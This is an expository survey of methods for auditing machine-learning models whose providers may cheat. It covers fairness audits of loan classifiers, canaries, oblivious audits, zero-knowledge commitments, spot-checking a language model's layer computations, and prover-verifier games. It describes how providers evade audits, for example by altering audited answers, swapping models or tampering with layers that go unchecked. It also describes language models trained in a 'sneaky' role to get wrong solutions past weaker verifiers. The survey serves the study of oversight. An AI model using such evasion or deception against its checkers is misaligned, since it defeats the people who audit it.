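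If the model is a decision tree, the provider can return the path that the input took through the tree. The auditor looks for the feature on that path. If the feature isn't there, the auditor picks a question on the path and changes the input so that it takes the other branch. In the worst case this explores the whole tree, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes. The averages over 1,000 runs were much lower:

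| Dataset and feature | Nodes in the tree | Queries using paths | Queries using random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Census income, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, sex | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

A feature can appear in a tree without affecting a decision, for example if both branches lead to a refusal. An auditor who finds the postcode on a path should therefore look for a responsive pair before accusing the bank of using it.

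### When the explanations may be false

All these query counts depend on the provider answering truthfully. If the bank answers from an entirely different model, Yadav and colleagues see no way for the auditor to detect this from the answers. They suggest that the bank give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries instead.

Yadav and colleagues also consider a provider that gives true decisions, perhaps because the auditor already knows some of them, but false explanations. The auditor can check an anchor by querying the model on random points drawn from it. Measuring the anchor's precision to within Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² queries. The random-pair test needs only about 1/Δ pairs to find a feature that matters in a share Δ of them. At Δ = 0.01 and 95% confidence, checking one anchor takes about 18,400 queries, while the whole random-pair test takes 299 pairs.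 The researchers therefore recommend the random-pair test, which doesn't use explanations, when the provider is likely to lie.

An auditor can confirm with one query that a counterfactual changes the decision, but checking that no closer input would also change it is much harder. Yadav and colleagues propose drawing random points closer to the original input than the supplied counterfactual. If one of them gets the opposite decision, the explanation is false, and the auditor can repeat the search within the smaller distance. They acknowledge that this may work badly in some cases. A bank that wants to hide its use of postcodes could supply a more distant counterfactual with the same postcode, and the auditor might never find the closer one.

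### How few altered answers it takes

A bank can also alter the decisions themselves. Suppose the regulator submits 3,500 applicants from each group, the true gap in approval rates is 0.10 and the legal limit is 0.05. Changing one refusal in the disadvantaged group to an approval raises that group's approval rate by 1/3,500. The bank must therefore change 0.05 × 3,500 = 175 decisions, or 2.5% of the 7,000 answers, to bring the measured gap down to the limit.

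*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* gives the general rule. If *n*<sub>min</sub> is the number of people in the smaller audited group, hiding the excess takes at least

$$(\text{true gap} - \text{limit}) \times n_{\min}$$

changes. An unbalanced sample makes cheating even easier. If the regulator submitted 6,500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B, 25 changes in group B would be enough. A larger balanced sample doesn't reduce the share of answers that the bank has to change, which stays at 2.5%. It makes the regulator's estimate more precise, but the estimate is of the gap that the bank chose to show.

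Providers have tailored their behaviour to regulators in practice. The same paper cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a tool for searching advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches then returned few scams, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on its advertisers.

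One defence is to include some applicants for whom the auditor already knows the model's real decision, for example because it queried the public version of the service earlier. Security researchers call such test cases canaries. If the provider changes *m* of *n* answers and each of *k* canaries has a probability *q* of going unrecognised, the chance of catching at least one change is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^{k}.$$

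If 175 of 7,000 answers are changed, the regulator needs 119 canaries for a 95% chance of detection when the bank recognises none of them, and 239 when it recognises half. For loans, canaries are hard to obtain because the regulator would have to apply as an ordinary customer. Another defence is to hide from the provider which queries count.

### Changing the model after the audit

The bank could also answer every query truthfully and change its classifier once the auditor has left. Yan and Zhang assume that it can't change the answers it gave, because the auditor could repeat those queries at any time. They also assume that the auditor knows the class of models the bank uses, such as linear classifiers. The bank can then switch to any model in that class that agrees with the original on the queried inputs. The set of these models is called the version space.

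If *h*\* is the original model, *S* the set of queries, *H*(*h*\*, *S*) the version space and μ(*h*) the gap of a model *h*, an estimate μ̂ is ε-manipulation-proof if

$$\max_{h\,\in\,H(h^*,S)} |\mu(h)-\hat\mu| \le \varepsilon.$$

The estimate has to stay accurate whichever of these models the bank adopts. The diameter of the version space is the difference between the largest and smallest gaps in it, with μ counted as negative if the classifier favours group B.

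A random sample can give an accurate estimate and still fail this test badly. Suppose last year's 10,000 applicants are the whole population, and the regulator queries 3,500 from each group. It finds the correct approval rates, 60% for group A and 45% for group B. The bank must keep those 7,000 decisions, but if its class of models is flexible enough, it can decide the other 3,000 freely. Approving all the remaining applicants in group A and refusing all those in group B raises the gap from 0.15 to 0.405. Doing the opposite lowers it to −0.195, so the diameter is 0.60.

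Yan and Zhang describe the best deterministic way to choose queries as a game against an opponent who gives the least helpful answers. For a version space *V*, the number of further queries needed is

$$\text{Cost}(V)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the diameter of } V \text{ is at most } 2\varepsilon,\\ 1+\min_x\max_y \text{Cost}(V_{x,y}) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where *V*<sub>x,y</sub> contains the models in *V* that give input *x* the label *y*. Always choosing the query with the lowest cost is optimal, but under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can even approximate this cost well.

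Their practical algorithm starts by guessing a classifier. It then looks for a small set of inputs such that all models in the class that agree with the guess on those inputs have nearly the same gap. If the bank's answers match the guess on every input in the set, the audit ends. Otherwise the algorithm uses the mismatch to improve its guess and tries again. In tests on COMPAS and a dataset of student grades using logistic regression, a linear method, it produced a smaller diameter than random sampling for every budget from 20 to 120 queries.

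### Models that can fit anything

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that choosing queries cleverly gives no advantage if the class of models can fit every possible labelling of the population. Whatever the queries, the diameter is

$$2 - (\text{share of group A queried} + \text{share of group B queried}).$$

In the example, this is 2 − (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.60. The regulator would have to query 95% of each group to reduce it to 0.10.

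This is because each answer reveals the model's decision for one person and doesn't restrict its decisions for anyone else. After any set of queries, the class still contains a model that approves all the remaining people in group A and refuses all those in group B, and another that does the reverse. Only the number of people queried in each group matters, so a random sample with the same number from each group works equally well. The result also applies if the auditor doesn't know which class of models the provider uses, because the auditor then has to allow for every labelling.

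Real models can't usually fit every labelling of a whole population, so Godinot and colleagues also studied a simpler class, dictionary models, which memorise the labels of *m* inputs and label every other input 0. In a simulated population of 1,000, even the best 300 queries only just reduced the diameter to 1 when the model could memorise 500 labels. With 100 queries and a model that could memorise more than about 700 labels, the best choice of queries was no better than a random one.

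They make a similar argument about models that can fit any moderately large set of labels and still predict well elsewhere, as large models often can. This version proves only a lower bound on the diameter. The bound doesn't depend on which people the auditor queries, but that alone doesn't show random sampling is best.

The researchers tested about 500 settings of linear models, perceptrons (also linear), decision trees and boosted trees, which add up many small trees, on COMPAS, census income data and student grades. They measured each setting's capacity by how well it could fit random labels. Then they queried a random tenth of each dataset and, among the models that agreed with the answers, searched for those with the largest and smallest gaps. The diameter, which is the difference between these two gaps, rose with capacity. On the census and student data, the most flexible tree models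 came close to the theoretical maximum, which is 1.8 when the auditor queries a tenth of each group.

The most flexible settings did not predict best on new data. On COMPAS and the census data, the best-predicting settings had diameters near zero, so a company that only wants accurate predictions will often choose a model that is easy to audit. But a company that wants to evade the audit can choose a more flexible setting, which in most cases reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

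That figure probably understates what a bank would lose by cheating. It compares the most accurate model under each setting, whereas the models at the extremes of the diameter decide the unqueried cases purely by group. A bank that approved everyone in group A would lose a lot of money on bad loans. The diameter therefore shows what the audit fails to rule out, which may be much worse than anything a profitable bank would do.

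Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a company can widen its existing gap after an audit of *B* people. Let *N* be the number of refused people in the favoured group plus the number of approved people in the other group, since changing any of those decisions widens the gap. If the company's models can fit anything, it can add at least

$$\frac{N-B}{\text{size of the larger group}}.$$

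The bank refused 2,000 people in group A and approved 2,250 in group B, so *N* = 4,250. After an audit of 1,000 people, the bank could add at least 0.65 to its gap of 0.15. After an audit of 4,000, the bound falls to 0.05, but only if the auditor uses every query on someone whose decision the bank would want to change, which the auditor can't do without knowing the decisions in advance.

Verma and colleagues found that, with ordinary models, the company had much less room to change the gap than the bound suggests. For logistic regression on COMPAS, it could hardly change the gap once the auditor had checked about 50 people. Choosing people near the decision boundary generally worked better than choosing them at random, including for a small neural network. So careful querying can still help when the auditor has good reason to believe the model is simple. Godinot and colleagues conclude that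 regulators should get more than query access, or require certificates from providers.

### Comparing the answers with independent labels

An auditor that can't trust a model's answers can compare them with the answers a competent model should give. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor has its own collection of correctly labelled cases. For loans, these would be people known to have repaid or defaulted. The auditor submits these cases to the bank, measures the gap in the answers and counts how often the answers disagree with the labels. If there are too many disagreements, it concludes that the bank has altered its answers.

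With *n* people in the audit, any set of answers can be pictured as a point in *n*-dimensional space. The answers the auditor finds plausible form a ball of radius τ around the point for the correct labels. Answers with no gap in approval rates lie on a flat surface, because having equal rates is a single linear condition. The bank's honest answers are somewhere in the ball. To look fair with the smallest possible change, the bank moves its answers to the nearest point on the surface. The auditor catches the bank if that point is outside the ball.

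The chance of detection depends on the distance δ from the correct labels to the fair surface. If the labels themselves have no gap, the surface passes through the centre of the ball. Moving a point in the ball straight to such a surface never takes it outside, so the auditor never detects anything. If δ equals τ, the surface only touches the ball, and the auditor is certain to detect the change. In between, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that the honest answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The formula they print for this case has a sign error, since it can give probabilities above 1. Working it out from the geometry, with ρ = δ/τ and *k* = (*n* − 1)/2, gives

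$$P = \frac{\int_0^{\rho}\left[(1-u^2)^{k}-(1-\rho^2)^{k}\right]du}{\int_0^{1}(1-u^2)^{k}\,du}.$$

With three people, this is (δ/τ)³. If δ is a tenth of τ, the chance of detection is about 20% with 100 people and about 98% with 1,000.

These numbers are too optimistic for most audits. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. The assumption therefore implies that an honest model's error rate is almost always just below the limit, so almost any change pushes it over. A real model's error rate may be further below the limit. Suppose the regulator allows 15% of answers to disagree with its labels, and the bank's honest answers disagree on 12%. Among 7,000 answers, the bank can add 210 errors without crossing the limit, and it needs only 175 changes to reduce its gap by 0.05.

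The experiments support this more cautious view. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained models to predict employment from US census records and to recognise attributes such as a smile in celebrity photographs. To simulate cheating, they applied four standard methods for making a classifier fairer, but only to the answers the auditor would see. A provider could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points, depending on the dataset and model.

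They then set the limit on disagreements at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained, and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. For the smile task, the gap that a provider could hide shrank to zero. In the other three tests, it stayed above zero even with the largest audits. Recognising a smile is easy, so competent models make few errors and the auditor can set a tight limit. Predicting employment is harder, so an altered answer is difficult to distinguish from an ordinary mistake. Predicting who will repay a loan is probably more like predicting employment.

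A tight limit can also lead the auditor to accuse honest providers. The theory avoids false accusations by assuming that the honest model is always inside the ball. But if the limit is the error rate of the best known model, a bank with an honest but mediocre classifier will exceed it.

The method also relies on the provider not knowing the auditor's labels. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the provider knows exactly which answers the auditor would find plausible, it can always give answers that look both fair and honest. For example, the bank could find people in group B whom its classifier wrongly refused and people in group A whom it wrongly approved. Correcting those answers would reduce both the gap between the groups and the number of disagreements with the auditor's labels, so the altered answers would look more honest than the real ones.

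This secrecy is hard to achieve for loans. If the regulator's labelled cases are the bank's own past borrowers, the bank already knows who repaid. The regulator would need repayment records from other lenders, which may cover few of the people this bank refused. It could also compare the answers with a second source that the bank doesn't control. These defences assume that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers what happens when several auditors combine their results and one of them colludes with the provider.

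## Holding a provider to one model

A regulator can measure a gap in approval rates with a few thousand queries, but a bank can make a gap of 0.10 look like 0.05 by changing one answer in forty. Cryptography can make this manipulation harder by forcing the bank to commit to its answers, or its whole model, before it learns what the regulator will check. The aim is to make checks designed for honest answers work again.

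This removes only the bank's chance to react. A classifier can still contain a prewritten rule that treats odd-looking test cases fairly, so the regulator still has to test the classifier on realistic applicants.

### Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and private retrieval

To commit to its model *m*, the bank runs a public procedure on *m* and a random number ρ, then publishes the short result, *c* = Commit(*m*; ρ). The commitment is hiding, which means that *c* reveals nothing about the model. It is also binding, which means that nobody can feasibly find a second model that could have produced the same *c*, so the bank can't later switch models and claim that the new one is the one it committed to.

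A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. The bank could use one to prove that the model behind *c* misclassifies at most 1,500 of 10,000 listed applicants, without disclosing the model. An honest bank can always complete the proof, and a bank without such a model has a negligible chance of doing so.

Private information retrieval hides the auditor's question from the bank. Suppose a table holds four answers and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts each number in the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends the encrypted list to the bank. The encryption lets the bank do arithmetic on the numbers without seeing them, so the bank multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results. The auditor decrypts the total and gets the third answer, but the bank can't tell which answer it supplied.

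### The oblivious audit

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, from August 2026, combines private retrieval with a commitment. For the bank, the audit would work like this:

1. The bank and the regulator agree on a large candidate set, say 70,000 applicants, half from each group.
2. The bank runs its classifier on all of them and commits to the resulting table of decisions.
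3. The regulator secretly draws 7,000 of the applicants at random and retrieves their decisions privately. A further proof lets it check that the bank answered from the committed table.
4. The regulator calculates the gap in those 7,000 decisions and passes or fails the bank.

The regulator sees no more decisions than in an ordinary audit, so the bank reveals no more about its model. But the bank has to complete the table without knowing which 7,000 decisions count, so it can't target its alterations at them.

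It can still alter the table as a whole. The gap in a large random sample will be close to the gap in the table, so the bank can pass with probability at least 1 − δ by bringing the table's gap some way below the limit. If *n*<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smaller group in the sample and *N*<sub>min</sub> its size in the candidate set, this takes

$$\left(\text{true gap} - \text{limit} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right) \times N_{\min}$$

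changes. With a true gap of 0.10, a limit of 0.05 and an 80% chance of passing, the formula gives about 3,200 changes, compared with 175 in an ordinary audit of 7,000 people.

That comparison overstates the method's advantage because the table is ten times longer than the ordinary audit. The chance of catching the bank depends on the share of answers it changes, and that share rises only from 2.5% to 4.6%. The paper also presents the formula as a lower bound, but its proof shows that this many changes are enough, not that the bank needs them all. By the usual normal approximation, about 2,100 changes, or 3.0% of the table, would be enough.

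The regulator can again use canaries, people whose real decisions it already knows. If the bank recognises none of them, the regulator needs about 100 for a 95% chance of catching a change at a share of 3.0%, compared with 119 at 2.5%. Hiding the audit set stops the easiest form of cheating but adds little protection against a bank willing to alter the whole table.

### Results and costs of the oblivious audit

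The paper reports larger gains on three datasets, covering credit card default, reoffending (COMPAS) and hate speech. It imagines a provider that wants to hide half of its gap and an auditor with 50 canaries. Four of the seven settings were:

| Dataset and groups | True gap | Changes needed, ordinary / oblivious | Chance of detection, ordinary / oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 / 156 | 68% / 90% |
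| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 / 79 | 44% / 68% |
| Credit card default, gender | 0.028 | 38 / 152 | 20% / 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.008 | 7 / 26 | 1.5% / 2.8% |

These detection rates are calculated from formulas rather than measured in trials. In all seven settings, the safety margin in the formula is larger than the limit itself, so no provider could reach the target. The paper instead counts the changes needed to remove the table's gap entirely. Removing the whole gap means changing twice the share of answers needed to hide half of it, which explains the near-doubling in several rows. For race in COMPAS, the normal approximation suggests that about 94 changes would already give the provider an 80% chance of passing. The auditor would then catch the provider about 75% of the time, better than 68% but well short of 90%.

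Small groups weaken the audit, as the hate speech row shows. The smaller language group makes up only 8% of the candidate set, so the provider can close the gap by changing very few answers. The paper recommends a large candidate set with many people from each group, and a sample that balances the groups.

Each retrieval from a 128 KiB table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, takes about a millisecond and 8 KiB of traffic. The regulator's 7,000 retrievals would take about eight seconds, plus some preparation. Each retrieval from an 8 GiB table takes 3.6 seconds. The bank also has to classify 70,000 applicants instead of 7,000, which requires little computation for decision trees but could require a lot for a large model.

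A stronger design would replace the agreed list with applicants that the regulator chooses and encrypts. The bank would run a committed model on them without seeing who they were. The paper describes this as too demanding for now because the bank would have to do every step of the model's computation on encrypted data, whereas retrieval needs only one multiplication of the table per applicant.

### Letting the owner do most of the evaluation

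Evaluating a model's answers can cost far more than obtaining them, especially if an expert has to judge each one. Couteau and colleagues divide this work between the owner and the auditor. With *g* again the margin between acceptable and unacceptable claims, the simplest version of their interactive proof is:

1. The auditor draws on the order of 1/*g*² records from the population and sends them to the owner.
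2. The owner evaluates every record and returns the results.
3. The auditor checks that the average matches the owner's claim, then evaluates on the order of 1/*g* randomly chosen records itself and compares the results.

Ignoring the constants, *g* = 0.05 means 400 evaluations for the owner and 20 for the auditor. Suppose the bank claims that its classifier misclassifies 10% of borrowers when it really misclassifies 15%. The sample will contain about 60 errors, but the bank has to report about 40, so it must falsify about 20 results, or one in twenty. Twenty random rechecks will find at least one falsified result about 64% of the time, and 59 will do so about 95% of the time.

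The constants can be large. Couteau and colleagues also have a more elaborate protocol that needs less communication, and their proof uses 4/(δ*g*²) owner evaluations, where δ limits one source of error. At *g* = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, that is 16,000 evaluations. They also prove that the auditor always needs at least on the order of 1/*g* evaluations and the two parties together need on the order of 1/*g*², so no protocol can improve on the general pattern.

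The auditor needs quite a lot of access for this to work. It must draw its own sample from the population and evaluate the rechecked records without relying on the owner. If the owner also supplied the answers for the rechecks, it could repeat its false results. The proof assumes that both parties query the same fixed model, but does not enforce this.

The method covers any claim about an average, and some claims that combine several averages. To check the demographic parity gap between two groups, the auditor verifies the share of all applicants who belong to each group and the share who belong to it and get approved. Dividing the second share by the first gives the group's approval rate. Small groups require more evaluations because dividing by a small share magnifies errors. If group B made up 5% of applicants, the auditor would need its shares to within about 0.0025 to know its approval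 rate to within 0.05. The owner would then need on the order of 160,000 evaluations and the auditor 400, unless they could sample from group B directly.

People can also disagree honestly about a result, such as whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Couteau and colleagues allow for this if the owner's and auditor's judgements differ on less than *g*/2 of the records. In their main protocol, the owner states a total for the whole sample and then splits it into smaller and smaller subtotals. The auditor follows a random branch down to a single record, evaluates it, and repeats this many times. It rejects if disagreements are more frequent than honest differences would explain. With *g* = 0.05 and honest disagreement on 1% of yes-or-no judgements, the auditor's work rises from the order of 20 evaluations to about 56, and the owner's from 400 to about 1,100.

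### Generated audit data

If a public program generates the records, the auditor can generate just the 20 or so it checks instead of collecting 400. The program's random seed can come from a lottery draw held after the owner has fixed its model. The owner then evaluates the resulting records once, and any number of auditors can each check its claims with about 20 evaluations.

The result describes the generated population, which may differ from the real one. If no event's probability differs by more than 0.01 between the two, an overall approval rate is off by at most 0.01. But for a group that makes up 5% of the generated records, the general bound allows the approval rate to be off by up to 0.5. An auditor should be very reluctant to certify fairness to small groups on generated data.

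### Commit, sample, prove

Zero-knowledge proofs can replace the auditor's direct access to the model. The provider commits to the model and proves that the model has the required property on a set of audit records. In July 2026, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues examined nine such schemes in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six would be vulnerable if the auditor used public data, as their designers had suggested.

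The proofs in these schemes are valid, but they cover only the audit records. A provider that sees those records before it commits to a model can prepare one that does well on them and behaves differently on other data. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. Statistical tests that compared the provider's training data with the audit data did not reliably detect this.

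Luck and colleagues therefore define success by the model's behaviour on the whole population, and they fix the order of the steps:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh random sample from the population and reveals it.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes the test on that sample.

Because the provider can't change the model after seeing the sample, the sample is independent of the model, and ordinary statistics apply. Suppose the requirement is an error rate of at most *t*. The auditor accepts if the error rate on *n* sampled records is at most *t* + δ. By Hoeffding's inequality,

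$$\Pr[\text{reject a model with true error} \le t] \le 2e^{-2n\delta^2},$$

$$\Pr[\text{accept a model with true error} > t+2\delta] \lesssim 2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

The second bound also includes a very small term for the chance that someone breaks the cryptography. With *t* = 0.15, δ = 0.02 and 10,000 records, the auditor accepts a sample error rate of up to 17%. A classifier that is wrong at most 15% of the time fails with probability below 0.001, and one that is wrong more than 19% of the time passes with probability below 0.001. The definition gives no guarantee for classifiers in between. Halving δ to 0.01 narrows this range but takes 40,000 records.

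This is completeness and soundness in the sense used for interactive proofs. Soundness holds for any model the provider might have prepared. The bank also can't switch to a different model after the audit, even one that makes the same decision as the original on every audited applicant, because the new model wouldn't match the commitment.

The auditor needs a fresh sample for each audit, because a provider that knows the old sample can prepare for it. An accuracy audit also needs correct labels, which refused applicants don't have. The same three steps work for the parity gap and require only each applicant's file and group, so a loan classifier's gap is easier to check than its accuracy.

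This approach doesn't extend easily to claims about training, such as that the provider protected the privacy of the people in its training data. A proof that the provider followed a training procedure correctly has limited value if the provider can choose misleading data to train on. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could digitally sign their own record so that the provider couldn't invent or duplicate people, but they leave the details to future work.

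The bank could certify one classifier and use another unless it also sends each applicant a zero-knowledge proof that the committed classifier produced her decision from her file. Luck and colleagues describe an existing scheme that can do this for a decision tree. The scheme's accuracy test would also fit into their three steps.

### Checking a language model's computation

Proving every step of a large language model's computation is slow. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a lighter scheme and compares it with zkLLM, which proves every step. The comparison used a model with 13 billion parameters that took about ten seconds to produce its output.

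| | zkLLM | TensorCommitments |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time for the provider | 803 seconds | 0.099 seconds |
| Time for the auditor | 3.95 seconds | 0.012 seconds |
| Attacks detected | 100% | 96% |

A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a large array of numbers to the next. In TensorCommitments, the provider commits to these arrays along with its output. The auditor then picks some layers and asks for particular numbers from their arrays. The provider proves that these numbers belong to the committed arrays, and the auditor recalculates them from the model's weights and the numbers they depend on. The auditor can do this without a graphics processor or a full rerun of the model.

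The commitment alone shows only that the provider hasn't changed the arrays since. A provider could run a cheaper model and commit to that model's arrays, so the evidence that it ran the right one comes from the recalculation. Suppose some layer has errors in a share *r* of its numbers. If the auditor picks that layer with probability *p* and checks *k* random numbers in it, the chance of accepting the false computation is at most about

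$$1 - p\left[1-(1-r)^k\right].$$

With *p* = 0.5, *r* = 0.01 and *k* = 100, this chance is 68%. If the provider altered most of the layer, the chance would be close to 50%. Checking more numbers would hardly lower it, so the auditor would have to check more layers.

Baser and colleagues have the auditor favour the layers that seem to influence the output most. They tested this against a provider that knew the auditor's policy. When the auditor always checked the most influential layers, the provider could always escape by tampering with other layers, but only 4% of attacks both escaped and changed the output. When the auditor chose layers at random, 20% of attacks escaped, and 11% both escaped and changed the output. Mixing the two policies gives every layer some chance of being checked.

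The scheme has other limits. It ignores errors below a set tolerance. It also depends on a trusted party to do a one-time setup, because anyone who kept the secret numbers from the setup could forge proofs. The auditor needs the model's weights, so the scheme as described suits a customer who pays a cloud company to run a public model, but not a regulator checking a vendor's secret model. The 96% detection rate is an average over the attacks that Baser and colleagues tried, so a provider with a better attack might escape detection more often.

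### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A bank's valid proof may establish less than a regulator thinks, because it can establish one of four claims without establishing the others: that one model produced the answers, that the bank uses this model on its customers, that the model has the stated property, and that its predictions are correct. A bank could answer a whole audit from one model and use another on its customers. It could also use the audited model on everyone and still have a large gap between groups.

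| | One model gave the answers | The provider uses that model | The model has the stated property | Its predictions are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious audit | No, but the provider fixed the answers in advance | Only canaries from the live service give evidence | For the committed table, within sampling error | No |
| Interactive proof for model evaluation | Assumed | Only if the auditor's rechecks reach the live model | Yes, within the chosen margin | On average, if accuracy is the stated property |
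| Commit-sample-prove | Yes | Only with a proof for each decision | Yes, within the chosen margin | On average, if accuracy is the stated property |
| TensorCommitments | Statistical evidence for each answer checked | Statistical evidence for each answer checked | No | No |

The oblivious audit doesn't establish even the first claim, because the bank could fill in its table by hand. The commitment would hold the bank to those decisions even if no classifier had made them. TensorCommitments, by contrast, can give a customer evidence that a particular answer came from the model she paid for, but that model may be biased or wrong.

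None of the four schemes shows that an individual prediction is correct. A certified error rate is an average, so the classifier may still be wrong about a particular refused applicant.

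## Language-model answers checked by weaker verifiers

A loan classifier outputs only a prediction, but a language model can also give arguments for an answer and respond to questions about it. A weaker verifier can therefore question the model, as in an interactive proof, and with well-chosen questions it can establish things it couldn't work out alone.

Suppose an expert claims that two wines are different, and a sceptic can't taste any difference. The sceptic tosses a coin to choose one, pours a glass where the expert can't see, and asks which wine it is. She does this ten times. If the wines differ, the expert can answer correctly every time, but if they are identical, the expert can only guess and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. The sceptic can therefore get strong evidence of a difference she can't taste, as long as the expert doesn't know how the coin landed.

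A prover can send a certificate, such as a graph colouring, in one message. If an efficient verifier can also ask the prover random questions, it can check claims for which nobody knows a short certificate. One example is the claim that the player to move in a large game of Hex can force a win, which is hard to certify because the opponent has so many possible replies. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that this kind of questioning works for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes extremely long.

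### What changes when the claim is a written answer

These proofs work only for claims with an exact mathematical meaning. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that the classical results assume a fully specified computation, whereas the quality of a legal contract, for example, depends on human judgement.

Part of an answer can sometimes be formalised. Suppose a bank's language model writes that an applicant's debts are too high for her income. A program can confirm that her debts are 45% of her income, but not that 45% is too high. Zhang and colleagues warn that a formal claim can pass a check without meaning the same as the original sentence, and that a quotation can match a source that is wrong.

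The classical theory also assumes that the verifier carries out every step correctly, but people and language models make mistakes.

### Training models to be checkable

One response is to train the prover and verifier against each other. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rewarded a verifier network for correct answers and a prover network for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that was correct. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the plus sign's coordinates, and the verifier learned to check that location. If there was no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most similar-looking patch, and the verifier rejected it. Verifiers trained with a prover that always cooperated were easy to deceive.

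Anil and colleagues also proved that the game reliably leads to a valid proof system only if the verifier chooses its strategy before the prover does and before it knows the particular problem. If the prover chooses first, its best strategy is to send nothing informative, because the verifier could adapt to whatever it sent.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to school maths problems. One language model played two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that a small verifier accepted. In the "sneaky" role, it earned them for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. In each round, a new verifier learned from solutions from earlier rounds. As the model's training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became more accurate on the helpful solutions. They became less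 accurate on the sneaky ones, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

Training worked when the verifier used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. At 1/10,000, training became unstable, and when the two models were the same size, the verifier stopped getting harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that other training settings would have fixed both problems.

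A model trained only for correct answers scored higher, but people found its solutions hard to judge. The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when its training also requires checkable solutions. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* puts it at 20 percentage points in this experiment, with 60% accuracy under that requirement and 80% without it.

### One model solves and another explains

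The same paper, from February 2026, proposes to avoid the tax by using separate models to solve and explain. A solver learns only to get the right answer and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites its solution in a form that a weaker verifier can check. The translator has a faithful role, in which it must keep the solver's answer, and a sneaky role, in which it argues for a wrong answer. In the sneaky role, it is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

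Let τ be the faithful translation, τ′ the sneaky one, and *v* the verifier's estimate that a solution is correct. The verifier tries to maximise

$$R_V=-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(v(\tau),\text{correct}(\tau))+\ell(v(\tau'),\text{correct}(\tau'))\bigr],$$

where ℓ penalises wrong estimates, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The translator tries to maximise

$$R_T=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(v(\tau),\text{faithful}(\tau))+r(v(\tau'),1-\text{correct}(\tau'))\bigr].$$

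The reward *r* is always higher for an output that fits the translator's role than for one that doesn't. Among outputs that fit, it is higher for more convincing ones.

The paper proves that if the verifier chooses its strategy first, the equilibria of this game are exactly the cases where the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. A perfect verifier is possible, so at equilibrium the verifier makes no mistakes on the translations it receives. If there were some other wrong solution that the verifier would accept, the sneaky translator would do better by switching to it. A faithful translator that had changed the solver's answer would do better by changing it back.

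At such an equilibrium, the verifier would also expose the solver's mistakes, because the faithful translator has to argue for whatever the solver answered, and a sound verifier rejects the argument if the answer is wrong. But the theorem assumes that the translator can find any convincing false proof that exists, which ordinary training can't guarantee.

The experiments used small, old models, with seven billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier. Accuracy on 1,024 school maths problems was:

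| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax disappeared. That is nearly automatic, since the translator's reward depends on keeping the answer. It is less certain that the translations are easier to check. They became shorter and more structured, and the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but nobody tested them on people. The paper acknowledges that the ordinary game may also have done badly because its prover had to write a checkable solution straight away, without working out the answer first.

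### Questioning models as they are

All of this training requires problems with known answers. *Trust but Verify*, from May 2026, uses existing models without further training. A prover model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five independent claims. A verifier model then has up to 12 turns, in which it can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim. If the verifier accepts and the prover has not changed its answer at any point, the system reports the answer as reliable. The other answers could go to a stronger model or a person.

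The study used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. "Accepted" in the table means accepted without a change of answer.

| Test | Prover and verifier | Share accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
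| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
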